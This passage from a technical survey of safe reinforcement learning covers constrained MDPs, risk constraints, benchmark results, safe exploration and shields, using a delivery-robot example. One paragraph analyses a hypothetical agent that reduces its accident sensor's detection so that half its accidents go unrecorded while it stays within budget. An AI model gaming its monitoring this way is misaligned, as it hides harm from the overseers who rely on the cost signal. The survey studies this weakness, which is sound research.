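where z′ is the violation after the step. Φ is zero while the agent is within its budget and rises with the violation beyond it. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel when they are summed, but here the final one stays. The total is the ordinary reward minus Φ of the final violation, so the added terms can change which policy is best.

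For tasks with a finite number of states, Yu and colleagues prove that the lost reward and the net violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, each is about 1,000 units after a million steps, an average of 0.001 per step. Because the violation is a net figure, a safe period can offset a dangerous one.

### What a budget rewards

A constrained agent gets no extra reward for being safer than its budget requires. Whenever harm brings extra reward, the best policy uses the whole budget, as the robot does with its 50 accidents per thousand deliveries. CPO's tendency to hold the cost at the limit therefore follows from its objective.

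If the budget is loose, the agent has no reason to prevent even easily avoidable harm. With a budget of 0.2 accidents per delivery, the robot stays well within budget even if it always drives Short, so λ drops to zero. Suppose a small detour on the Short route halved the accidents and reduced the reward by 0.01 points. The constrained robot would ignore the detour, but a robot with a fixed penalty of only 1 point per accident would take it, because it would lower the penalty by 0.05 points and the reward by 0.01.

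The constraint also applies only to recorded cost. Suppose again that the robot can give up 1 point per delivery to halve the chance that a sensor detects an accident, and that the budget is 0.05 recorded accidents per delivery. Driving Short with detection halved earns 9 points and produces exactly 0.05 recorded accidents per delivery. Tossing a coin to choose the route, without reducing detection, earns only 8. The robot therefore reduces detection on every trip, and a thousand deliveries lead to about 100 accidents, of which about 50 are recorded.

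A high fixed penalty would have prevented this. At 100 points per detected accident, the robot still did best by taking the Long route, even though it could hide. The primal-dual loop never reaches such a high penalty, because λ stops rising once the recorded cost matches the budget. Lowering the budget to 0.025 would bring the true rate down to 0.05, but only a designer who already knew that half the accidents went unrecorded would choose that number.

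Ray and colleagues discuss the broader objection that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem. They reply that an algorithm can learn costs from human judgements, as it can learn rewards. They also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. This would justify more effort on a good cost function, but an agent could still exploit its remaining flaws.

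### Averages and rare disasters

An expected cost can be low because the harm is mild, rare, or both. Suppose the delivery robot gets a third route, over an old bridge. The Bridge route earns 10 points, and one trip in 10,000 ends in a collapse with a cost of 500 units. Its expected cost is 0.05 per delivery, exactly the budget, so the constrained robot drives over the bridge every time.

| Per delivery | Short half the time | Bridge every time |
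|---|---|---|
| Reward | 8 | 10 |
| Expected cost | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of any harm | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Average cost of the worst 0.1% of trips | 1 | 50 |

A chance constraint limits how often the total cost of an episode may exceed a threshold. For instance, it may require that at least 95% of deliveries cause no harm. The bridge easily meets this requirement because the constraint counts bad episodes regardless of how bad they are. A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 0.1%. A limit of 1 on this average allows the Short route and excludes the bridge. To check such a limit from experience alone, however, the robot would need to make enough trips to observe a collapse.

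Jiang and colleagues showed that their penalty for breaking a cost limit can produce either kind of constraint. If the agent loses the same number of points in every episode that breaks the limit, no matter when or by how much, the best policy also solves a problem with a chance constraint. If the penalty is proportional to the excess over the limit, the best policy solves a problem that bounds the average excess, which is closely related to CVaR. The size of the penalty determines how strict the constraint is, so the designer still has to search for the right value.

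Chance constraints are harder to compute with than expected budgets. An expected total is the sum of the expected costs of single steps, but the probability of exceeding a threshold depends on how those costs combine over an episode. A cost of 3 may be harmless early on and break the limit later. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, deal with this by tracking the remaining budget b. Under a given policy, the probability of running out is

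q(s, b) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b′),

where a is the policy's action, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and b′ is the budget left after the step. Their full version also keeps track of time. It replaces the unknown probabilities with cautious estimates, so that the result is an upper limit on the risk.

The agent can then use the same data to check any number of candidate policies. Lu and Yi prove that their method needs close to the smallest possible amount of data. Halving the safety margin that the agent must verify takes about four times as many samples. The result assumes that a separate program can find the best policy among those that pass, which may take a lot of computing time.

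Experiments in *Saute RL* show that an agent with a low average cost can still have high costs in some episodes. In a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals, an unconstrained agent had an average cost of about 20 per episode during training, and one episode in a hundred had a cost above 68. An agent with a PID-controlled multiplier had a lower average of 14, but one episode in a hundred exceeded 83. A method based on CVaR had an average of 1 and still exceeded 39 in one episode in a hundred.

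The Sauté method adds the remaining budget to the state and penalises the agent heavily for exhausting it. This lets the agent become more careful as the budget runs low, which a policy based only on the agent's surroundings cannot do. The method's average cost was 0.2, and at least 99% of its episodes had no cost. Its task score was 2.8, against 3.0 for the unconstrained agent. A shield with a risk threshold acts at a still finer scale, on each action.

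### Benchmark results

With their 2019 proposal, Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes boxes. The robot incurs a cost whenever it enters a danger zone or touches something it should avoid. They compared two unconstrained policy-gradient methods, PPO and TRPO, with versions that adjust a multiplier and with CPO. The table gives averages over 18 tasks as a fraction of PPO's results. "Excess cost" is how much the trained agent exceeds its budget.

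| Method | Final reward | Excess cost | Cost per step over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods almost eliminated the excess cost but lost at least two thirds of the reward. CPO kept much more reward but far exceeded its cost budget, despite its theoretical guarantee. The tasks were harder than those of 2017, with a new random layout in every episode.

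*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later introduced an expanded set of tasks. In six tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward for moving fast but has to stay within a speed limit. PPO with a multiplier incurred 98% less cost than plain PPO and earned 45% less reward. Much of that loss in reward was unavoidable, because the constraint limits the speed that earns the reward.

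Navigation tasks, which involve more chance, gave less consistent results. In the next table, the first number in each cell is the reward as a fraction of plain PPO's, and the second is the cost as a multiple of the budget, so a cost above 1 breaks the constraint.

| Task | PPO | PPO with multiplier | PPO with PID | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 1.00 / 38.33 | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.51 / 0.41 | 0.52 / 0.56 |
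| Simple robot, reaching goals | 1.00 / 1.93 | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.31 / 1.05 | 0.78 / 1.10 |
| Car, reaching goals | 1.00 / 2.38 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.03 / 2.47 | 0.78 / 1.63 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 1.00 / 16.09 | 0.01 / 0.47 | −0.10 / 0.40 | 0.08 / 1.75 |

Across 20 navigation tasks, the final policies exceeded the budget on 6 tasks for PPO with an ordinary multiplier, 11 for PPO with PID control and 12 for CPO. Ji and colleagues found that PID control made severe violations less frequent during training, but this evidently did not ensure that an agent finished within its budget.

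Even when PPO with an ordinary multiplier met the budget, as it did in 14 navigation tasks, it earned less than a tenth of plain PPO's reward in 6 of them. In one of those 6, where a car presses buttons, it used less than half its budget and earned almost nothing, although the best policy in a CMDP earns as much reward as the budget allows.

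## Exploring without breaking the constraint

A constrained agent can finish training within its budget and still do a great deal of harm during training. As the delivery robot alternates between Short and Long in the primal-dual loop, its expected cost is 0.05 accidents per delivery above the budget in one round and 0.05 below it in the next. Over 100 rounds these differences add up to zero, even though the robot broke the constraint in 50 of them. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this error cancellation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* and point out that the usual guarantees for primal-dual methods allow it.

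Cancellation matters most when later caution cannot offset the damage from one bad episode. For example, if a car crashes into a wall, driving too carefully in the next episode does not undo the crash.

Müller and colleagues therefore add up only the excesses, which gives 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 for the robot's 100 rounds. Their algorithm stops the oscillation by adding two small terms to the Lagrangian, a bonus for random behaviour and a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. At a multiplier of 40, where every mixture of routes used to be equally good, the bonus makes the coin toss the single best policy. Müller and colleagues prove that the sum of the excesses then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average excess shrinks towards zero. But the algorithm starts with no information about the environment, so it can break the constraint early in training.

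### Pessimism about cost, optimism about reward

To stay within the constraint from the first episode, an agent needs some knowledge to start from. Most safe exploration methods follow the same procedure:

1. Start with a policy, or a set of states, that the designer knows to be safe.
2. Estimate costs or dynamics from the data so far, with a confidence interval around each estimate.
3. Allow only behaviour that would be acceptable at the bad end of the interval.
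4. Collect data within these limits, update the intervals and repeat.

As the intervals shrink, the agent can rule out more of the bad possibilities, so the range of permitted behaviour grows.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies this procedure to cost budgets. The agent first repeats a known safe policy until it has enough data to confirm that other policies are safe too. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the budget. The optimism makes the agent explore, because an unfamiliar action might have a high reward.

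Suppose the delivery robot knows that Long never leads to an accident but knows nothing about Short. It has to assume that every Short trip could end in an accident, so with a budget of 0.05 it may drive Short on at most 5% of its trips. Suppose 10 of its first 100 Short trips end in accidents. A standard 95% upper bound on the accident probability is then 0.22, and the robot may drive Short on about 22% of its trips. After 1,000 Short trips with 100 accidents, the bound is 0.14 and the permitted share is 36%. With more data the share approaches 50%, the most the budget allows at a 10% accident rate.

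The robot never exceeds its budget in this example, yet it has 100 accidents in its first 1,000 Short trips. "Zero violation" means only that the expected cost of every policy it uses is within the budget.

Liu and colleagues prove that their agent achieves zero violation with high probability, while its total lost reward grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. The bound on the lost reward is inversely proportional to the part of the budget that the known safe policy leaves unused. If that policy used 0.04 of the robot's budget of 0.05, the bound would be about five times as high as for a policy with no accidents. When the agent knows no safe policy, a second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts. This total is a net figure, so it again allows errors to cancel.

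### A safe set that grows by one state

A limit on the average number of accidents still lets the robot have some while it gathers information. When a single mistake could destroy the robot, designers often look for a set of safe states instead. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) gives each state a safety value that must be at least h. The agent doesn't know these values but can take noisy measurements of them in the states it visits.

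The agent can judge a state before visiting it only if nearby states have similar values. Turchetta and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that turns scattered measurements into an estimate and a confidence interval for every state. They also assume a limit L on how fast the safety value can change with distance. A new state s passes the safety test if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

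l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where l(s′) is the lower end of the confidence interval at s′ and d is the distance between the two states.

Suppose the delivery robot explores an icy lane with cells A, B, C and D in a row. A cell is safe if its grip score is at least 1, and the score changes by at most 0.3 from one cell to the next. At first the robot knows only that A is safe. A's score could be exactly 1, so B's could be as low as 0.7, and the robot must stay out of B.

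The robot now measures a score of 1.5 in A. Its sensor is accurate to within 0.1 about 95% of the time, so the confidence interval for A is 1.4 to 1.6. Even if A's score is at the lower end, B's must be at least 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1, so B passes the test. C's score could still be as low as 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, so C fails and the measurement adds only B.

### Being able to return

A state can be harmless in itself but impossible to leave. If the lane slopes so steeply that the robot can roll from A to B but cannot climb back, it may be stuck in B permanently. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to skiing into a valley with no lift. They point out that most exploration algorithms assume an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which is false for a machine that can break.

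"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" defines a policy as δ-safe if an agent that stops exploring at a random time can still return home with a probability of at least δ. This probability must account for the agent's uncertainty about its environment, which can be hidden by a model that averages over the possible environments. Suppose a door on the way home either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. In the average model, each push opens the door with probability 0.5, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get home eventually, but in reality it has a 50% chance of being locked out forever.

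Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check and still guarantees δ-safety, though it may exclude some safe policies. The algorithm first plans the best way home from every state, then plans exploration with a limit on the risk of not getting back.

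They tested the algorithm on a simulated rover in a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain the algorithm removed in 15,000 steps, measured as a reduction in entropy.

| Required probability of return | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
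| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the others, rovers with looser requirements learned more, but a requirement of 0.70 allowed up to a 30% chance of being stranded. A rover that used only the average model to check whether it could get home did as badly as the one with no requirement.

Turchetta and colleagues combine the return requirement with their safety test. The agent may enter a new state only if it can reach it from the safe set and return through states that also pass the test. Among the states it may enter, it looks for "expanders", where a favorable measurement could add new states to the set, and visits the one with the widest confidence interval.

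In their own Mars simulation, an agent that ignored the return requirement soon got stuck, and one that ignored the safety test drove over the edge of a crater. An agent that met both requirements but did not look for expanders stayed safe and explored only a small part of the area. The full method explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in the same number of iterations. It used narrower confidence intervals than the safety proof requires, so the proof does not cover this result.

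### Three experiments from 2026

Safe sets are practical on small grids, but a fast robot has too many possible states to check one by one. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy, the prior, and lets a learning policy act for as long as the prior could still take over safely. Before each action, the paper's algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the prior takes over afterwards. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6, and the prior would add an estimated 3, plus a margin of 2 for uncertainty. The total of 11 exceeds the budget, so the prior takes over immediately.

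Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks, including walking robots and a race car. All four started from the same prior, which came from a simulator with slightly wrong physics. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. The researchers then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five training runs, it roughly doubled the prior's reward while keeping its average cost within the budget. The safety proof assumes that the prior is safe under every model of the environment that the designer considers possible.

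*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the margin for uncertainty with a set of sampled models. Each model is a different guess at how the environment works, and the policy must stay within the budget in all of them. If some safe policy visits sufficiently uncertain states, the agent must choose one that does.

The method, SBSRL, was tested on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. With 30 sampled models and five training runs per task, it never violated the constraint and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the constraint on both tasks. The main experiments used a faster sampling procedure than the one in the safety proof, but the procedure from the proof also produced no violations and earned similar rewards.

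On the real race car, SBSRL used five neural networks as its models and had no formal guarantee. The cost was the energy of collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed minor contact with the tyres. After preparation with 25,000 recorded time steps from a safe but mediocre policy, SBSRL trained for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within its budget, while the average-model version had higher costs.

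Murali, Deka and Baumann return to grids and try to make safe sets cheaper to compute. The time a Gaussian process needs for an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026), each estimate is a weighted average of nearby measurements, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has. In the simplest version, all n measurements within a distance w count equally, and the confidence interval extends

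Lw + (σ/n) · √(2(1 + n) · ln(2N√(1 + n)/δ))

on either side of the estimate. Here σ describes the noise, N is the number of states and δ is the permitted probability of error.

In their test on a grid of 400 cells, L was 0.08, w was 1, σ was 0.04 and δ was 0.05. The estimate is accurate to within 0.33 after one measurement and to within 0.10 after 100. An ordinary 95% interval for a single measurement would extend only 0.08 either side. The wider interval has to hold for all cells and time steps at once, and it always extends at least Lw = 0.08 either side because nearby cells may have different values.

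On a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees were unsafe, the method had no violations and a Gaussian-process method had one. The new method's final policy earned an average reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for the Gaussian-process method, and its exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73. A single violation is little evidence of a difference in safety, and the Gaussian-process method could stop expanding its safe set early, which may explain part of the reward gap. The paper also reports 1,979 safe cells for the new method, although the grid has only 1,600 cells. The new method's guarantee assumes that the agent knows where each action leads, starts in a safe area and knows the correct value of L.

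### What the agent seeks out and what it misses

In the icy lane, suppose the robot moves to B and measures a score of 1.2. Even if that measurement is exact, the score in C could be 0.9, so the robot never enters C. If the true score in C is 1.05, the robot is avoiding a safe cell, and more measurements in A and B won't correct the mistake. If the lane is a shortcut worth 10 points, the robot will keep taking the Long route, which is worth 6.

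Vignola and colleagues prove that their final policy is nearly as good as any policy that the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones. A better policy may exist, but the agent cannot find it safely if it would have to pass through unsafe policies first. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which safer training can prevent an agent from discovering a better policy, including one that is safer in the long run.

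Exploration also sends the agent to the places where its safety estimate is most likely to be wrong. Expanders and rewards for visiting uncertain states favour the edge of what the agent knows. The robot's calculation assumed that the grip score falls by at most 0.3 between neighbouring cells. If a patch of ice can lower it by 0.6, B could have a score of 0.8, and the robot would still enter it. The agent also has few accidents to learn from, so its data may contain little evidence of such an error.

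Whether the agent learns to avoid danger itself or relies on the prior to do so depends on how training treats a takeover. SOOPER trains its policy in a learned model of the environment. An episode there ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would still earn. The agent can earn more by finding a safe route that needs no takeover, and takeovers became rarer during training. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, costs stayed high on the cart-pole and race-car tasks because the learning policy got no feedback about takeovers.

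### Where the first safe policy comes from

All these guarantees depend on prior knowledge, which is often missing where people most want safe exploration. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) assumes a safe starting policy because an agent that knows nothing about its environment would struggle to meet the constraint in its first episodes. Vignola and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", because there would then be no evidence that any policy is safe.

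Designers may be able to get this knowledge from a simulator. The simulator doesn't have to be exact if the designer can bound how far it differs from reality and train a prior that is safe across that range. In the simulated race-car task, SOOPER's prior came from a model that ignored how the tyres interact with the ground, but the agent still stayed within its budget in a more realistic model. The bound is an assumption, though, and if the designer sets it too low, the prior may be unsafe.

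A prior can also be trained on recorded data. Wendl and colleagues trained a second prior for the real car from 25,000 recorded time steps, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the budget. The policy from the simulator drove the car to collect these data. Vignola and colleagues allowed the data for their simulated benchmarks to come from a potentially unsafe policy. If data are collected that way, some of the harm may occur before safe exploration begins.

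The assumption is easiest to meet when a slow but safe routine already exists, such as the Long route. Without one, the agent may have to break the constraint for a while to find a safe policy. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows violations only during an initial estimation phase, limits the violation in each episode, and proves that with high probability every later policy is safe.

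## Shields and safety filters

With the safe exploration methods above, the agent learns about danger from its own data. If the designer has a model of what can go wrong, a program can compute which actions are safe before training starts. A shield then restricts the agent to those actions, during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from software verification, where engineers attach a small checking component to a system too complex to verify as a whole.

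### Building a shield

To build a shield, the designer needs a safety rule and a model of how the environment can respond to each action. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate both with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, while between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, which is not part of the safety rule.

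The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It has to act well before the tank is full because the valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

The program finds such limits by working backwards from the harm. It treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst response the model allows:

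1. Mark every state that breaks the safety rule.
2. Mark any other state in which every available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.
4. In each unmarked state, allow exactly those actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

Suppose the delivery robot drives along a one-way road with two lanes, A and B, each four cells long. At every step it moves one cell forward and either stays in its lane or changes to the other. Cell A4 contains a deep hole. Cells A2 and A3 are icy, so a robot that tries to change lanes there may slide straight ahead instead.

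The program starts by marking A4. It then marks A3, because driving straight from there leads into the hole and a lane change may fail and lead there too. It marks A2 because both moves from there could lead to A3. A1 is dry, and a lane change there always takes the robot to B2, which is unmarked. The program finds no more states to mark and stops. The table shows the moves the shield allows.

| Lane | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
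|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Change lane | Dangerous | Dangerous | Hole |
| B | Straight | Straight | Straight | End of road |

A robot in A1 must change lanes immediately, although the hole is three moves away. A simpler rule that only blocked driving straight into the hole would first apply in A3, where the robot may no longer be able to avoid it.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way restricts the agent as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. For instance, driving straight from A1 leads to the hole if two lane changes then fail.

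The time needed to compute a shield grows in proportion to the size of the model. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety. For example, a delivery drone's model needs the positions of buildings but not the temperature or the drone's destination. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

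### Listing actions or replacing them

A pre-shield, which lists the allowed actions in advance, requires a learning algorithm that can take such a list as input. Several common algorithms, including PPO, have versions that accept one.

A post-shield, which replaces unsafe actions proposed by the agent, works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training. The designer must specify the replacement. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) suggests a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest estimated value.

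The action a shield substitutes for an unsafe one can affect what the agent achieves. Alshiekh and colleagues let their agent rank actions, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. In a grid with a moving opponent, the agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals. It settled on a worse path when it proposed one action per step or was penalized for unsafe proposals.

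With either kind of shield, the agent in effect faces a new MDP that combines the environment and the shield. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs therefore still converges, provided that the shield's rule for choosing replacement actions doesn't change over time. The agent may also need to observe the shield's memory. For example, the water tank's shield tracks how long the valve has been open, and without this information the agent would see the same action sometimes succeed and sometimes fail for no apparent reason.

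### Allowing a small risk

A worst-case shield blocks every action that could lead to harm. It blocks the Short route even if the probability of an accident is one in a billion. If the Long route also had a tiny risk, the robot would have no permitted route.

A probabilistic shield instead allows actions whose risk stays below a limit δ. The risk of taking action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

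where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of harm that the agent could achieve from s′ onwards. Designers often count only harm within a fixed number of steps, such as the battery life of a drone, because over an unlimited time even a very rare failure becomes almost certain.

Suppose a lane change on ice fails with probability 0.1. In A3, a lane change has a risk of 0.1. In A2, driving straight also has a risk of 0.1, since the robot can still try to change lanes in A3. A lane change in A2 has a risk of only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With a risk limit of 0.05, the robot may drive from A1 into A2 but must then try to change lanes. If it slides into A3, no move meets the limit, and the shield of Pranger and Könighofer would fall back on the least risky move, which is another lane change.

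The robot's choice of route shows a weakness of this method. A limit of 0.1 on the probability of an accident per trip allows the robot to take Short every time, but over 20 trips the probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88.

Applying the limit to all 20 trips together doesn't help. Before each trip, the shield computes the risk of driving Short once and Long from then on. This risk is always 0.1, so the shield allows Short every time. The calculation assumes that the robot will drive Long on every later trip, but nothing forces it to.

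*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses two ways to avoid this problem. A shield could forbid a second risky action after the first, but this shield is hard to compute and restricts the agent even when the earlier risk did no harm. A shield could also forbid the risky action altogether, but in other tasks that rule may leave the agent with no action to take. The article accepts the accumulation of risk in exchange for a simpler shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable.

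### Keeping track of the remaining risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prevent the accumulation by adding a remaining risk budget q to the agent's state. With each action, the agent also assigns a new budget q′ to every state that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q and q′(s′) ≥ m(s′).

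The first condition prevents the budget from growing on average. The second prevents the agent from assigning a state less risk than the lowest it can achieve there. A state in which an accident has happened must have a budget of 1.

Suppose the robot starts a run of 20 trips with a budget of 0.2. If it drives Short, the new budget q′ after a trip without an accident must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9q′ ≤ 0.2, so q′ is at most 0.111. After a second Short trip without an accident, q′ is at most 0.012. A third Short trip would need a budget of 0.1, so the robot can no longer choose it with certainty. It can still take Short with a probability of 0.12 and Long otherwise, which uses up the budget. The total probability of an accident is then exactly 0.2.

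A shield with a risk budget can also reproduce the best policy of a constrained MDP. With a risk limit of 0.05 for a single trip, an ordinary shield blocks Short, but this one allows the coin toss that earns 8 points on average.

"Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning" proves that every policy within the budget meets the overall limit, and that the best of these policies earns as much as any policy that meets the limit. This requires exact values of m, though slightly cautious estimates come close. On six small tasks, the shielded agent stayed within its risk limit throughout training and earned more than CPO or PPO with a multiplier. It learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent on two tasks with lava, where the direct path was too dangerous and it had to find another.

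*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also stores a remaining safety budget in the state. *RECREG* (2026) instead gives each step its own risk budget and lets the agent act freely only if a safe backup policy could take over afterwards with a risk below that budget. If the step budgets add up to at most 0.2, the risk of the whole run is at most 0.2, because the probability of at least one accident is never more than the sum of the probabilities of the individual accidents.

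*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the model with a learned estimate of future cost and limits the expected cost instead of the probability of harm. If the estimate is off by at most Δ, the method guarantees only that the expected cost exceeds the budget by no more than 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2, which is large relative to the budgets of 5 and 10 used in the experiments. The agent mostly stayed within these budgets, with occasional small violations.

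### Two delivery-drone demonstrations

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, includes two demonstrations in which a simulated drone learns to deliver packages. In one, it must avoid buildings and a second drone. The designers computed a pre-shield under the assumption that the second drone tries to cause a collision. They penalized both the shielded and the unshielded agent for each violation.

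Across five runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned to deliver packages much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually reached a similar reward but only after many collisions. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield handled it from the start.

In the other demonstration, the drone flies between buildings in wind that has a 5% chance of blowing it off course at each step. The designers compared an unshielded agent with three shields that limited the risk of a crash within the next 20 steps.

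| Risk limit | Path the drone learned |
|---|---|
| No shield | Shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings |
| 0.05 | Between the buildings, slightly further from them |
| 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly further from them |
| 0 | All the way around a building |

Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training. The agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 also learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a limit of 0. A shield only removes options, so it cannot increase the highest possible reward. The unshielded agent must therefore have settled on a worse path, even by its own reward, which included a crash penalty. The agent with a limit of 0 took a detour because that limit ruled out the most rewarding paths.

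Shields do not always speed up learning. Alshiekh and colleagues found that a shield helped a simulated car learn to drive around a block. In an Atari submarine game, a shield prevented violations but made no difference to the score. In a more recent test by Pranger and Könighofer, an agent crossed slippery ground next to lava. With shields set to limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

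### Can filtering preserve performance?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a safety filter, the counterpart of a shield for continuous states, need not lower the reward an agent can eventually reach. Many researchers have assumed that filters lower this reward and also slow learning.

Their theorem concerns failures that must never happen. Let Ω be the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in Ω. A perfect filter φ replaces each unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. On the icy road, Ω consists of A1 and lane B, and a perfect filter allows the same moves as the shield.

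Apart from some technical conditions, the theorem assumes that:

- Ω is not empty, and every training episode starts in it;
- the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time;
- the rewards are bounded;
- a perfect filter exists and stays in place during and after training.

Under these assumptions, the agent never fails, whatever its policy. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the filter. The resulting policy, combined with the filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

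The extended version, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), contains the full proof. An agent that starts in Ω stays safe because, at every step, the filter lets through only an action that keeps it in Ω. To show convergence, the proof treats the filter as part of the environment, so proposing action a in state s has the consequences of executing φ(s, a). Since the filter never changes, this is an ordinary MDP, though the learning algorithm's usual requirements, such as sufficient exploration, must still hold in it.

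To compare the rewards, let V(s) be the best return the agent can achieve from state s. With the filter,

V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′)],

where E V(s′) is the expected best return from the next state. For an agent that chooses only safe actions,

V(s) = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′)].

The filter never outputs an unsafe action, and it leaves safe proposals unchanged. Maximizing over all proposals in the first equation therefore gives the same result as maximizing over the safe actions in the second. Because γ is less than 1, each equation has only one solution, so the best returns are equal.

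For the delivery robot, a filter that tolerates no risk replaces Short with Long. This reduces the reward from 10 points per delivery to 6, the most that any policy without accidents can earn. The whole 4-point loss comes from the safety rule rather than from using a filter to enforce it. A penalty or a budget that ruled out all accidents would also reduce the reward to 6.

The theorem applies to the policy and the filter together. A robot that proposes Short on every trip counts as optimal here, so the theorem doesn't cover what happens if someone removes the filter.

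### The filters in practice

Computing a perfect filter is rarely possible. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and their own tasks have at least 40 observation variables. They therefore trained a fallback policy to keep a simulated car safe and used that policy to build two approximate filters.

The value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate whether an action is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the car stops without a violation, because a stationary car is safe in these tasks.

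They tested both filters on two Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each. In the Goal task, a car must reach a target without hitting pillars or leaving a walled area. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast around a circle and must stay inside the walls. The filtered agents used SAC, a standard algorithm. The comparison methods were CPO and an unfiltered version of SAC that ended each episode at the first violation.

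| Method | Violations during training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
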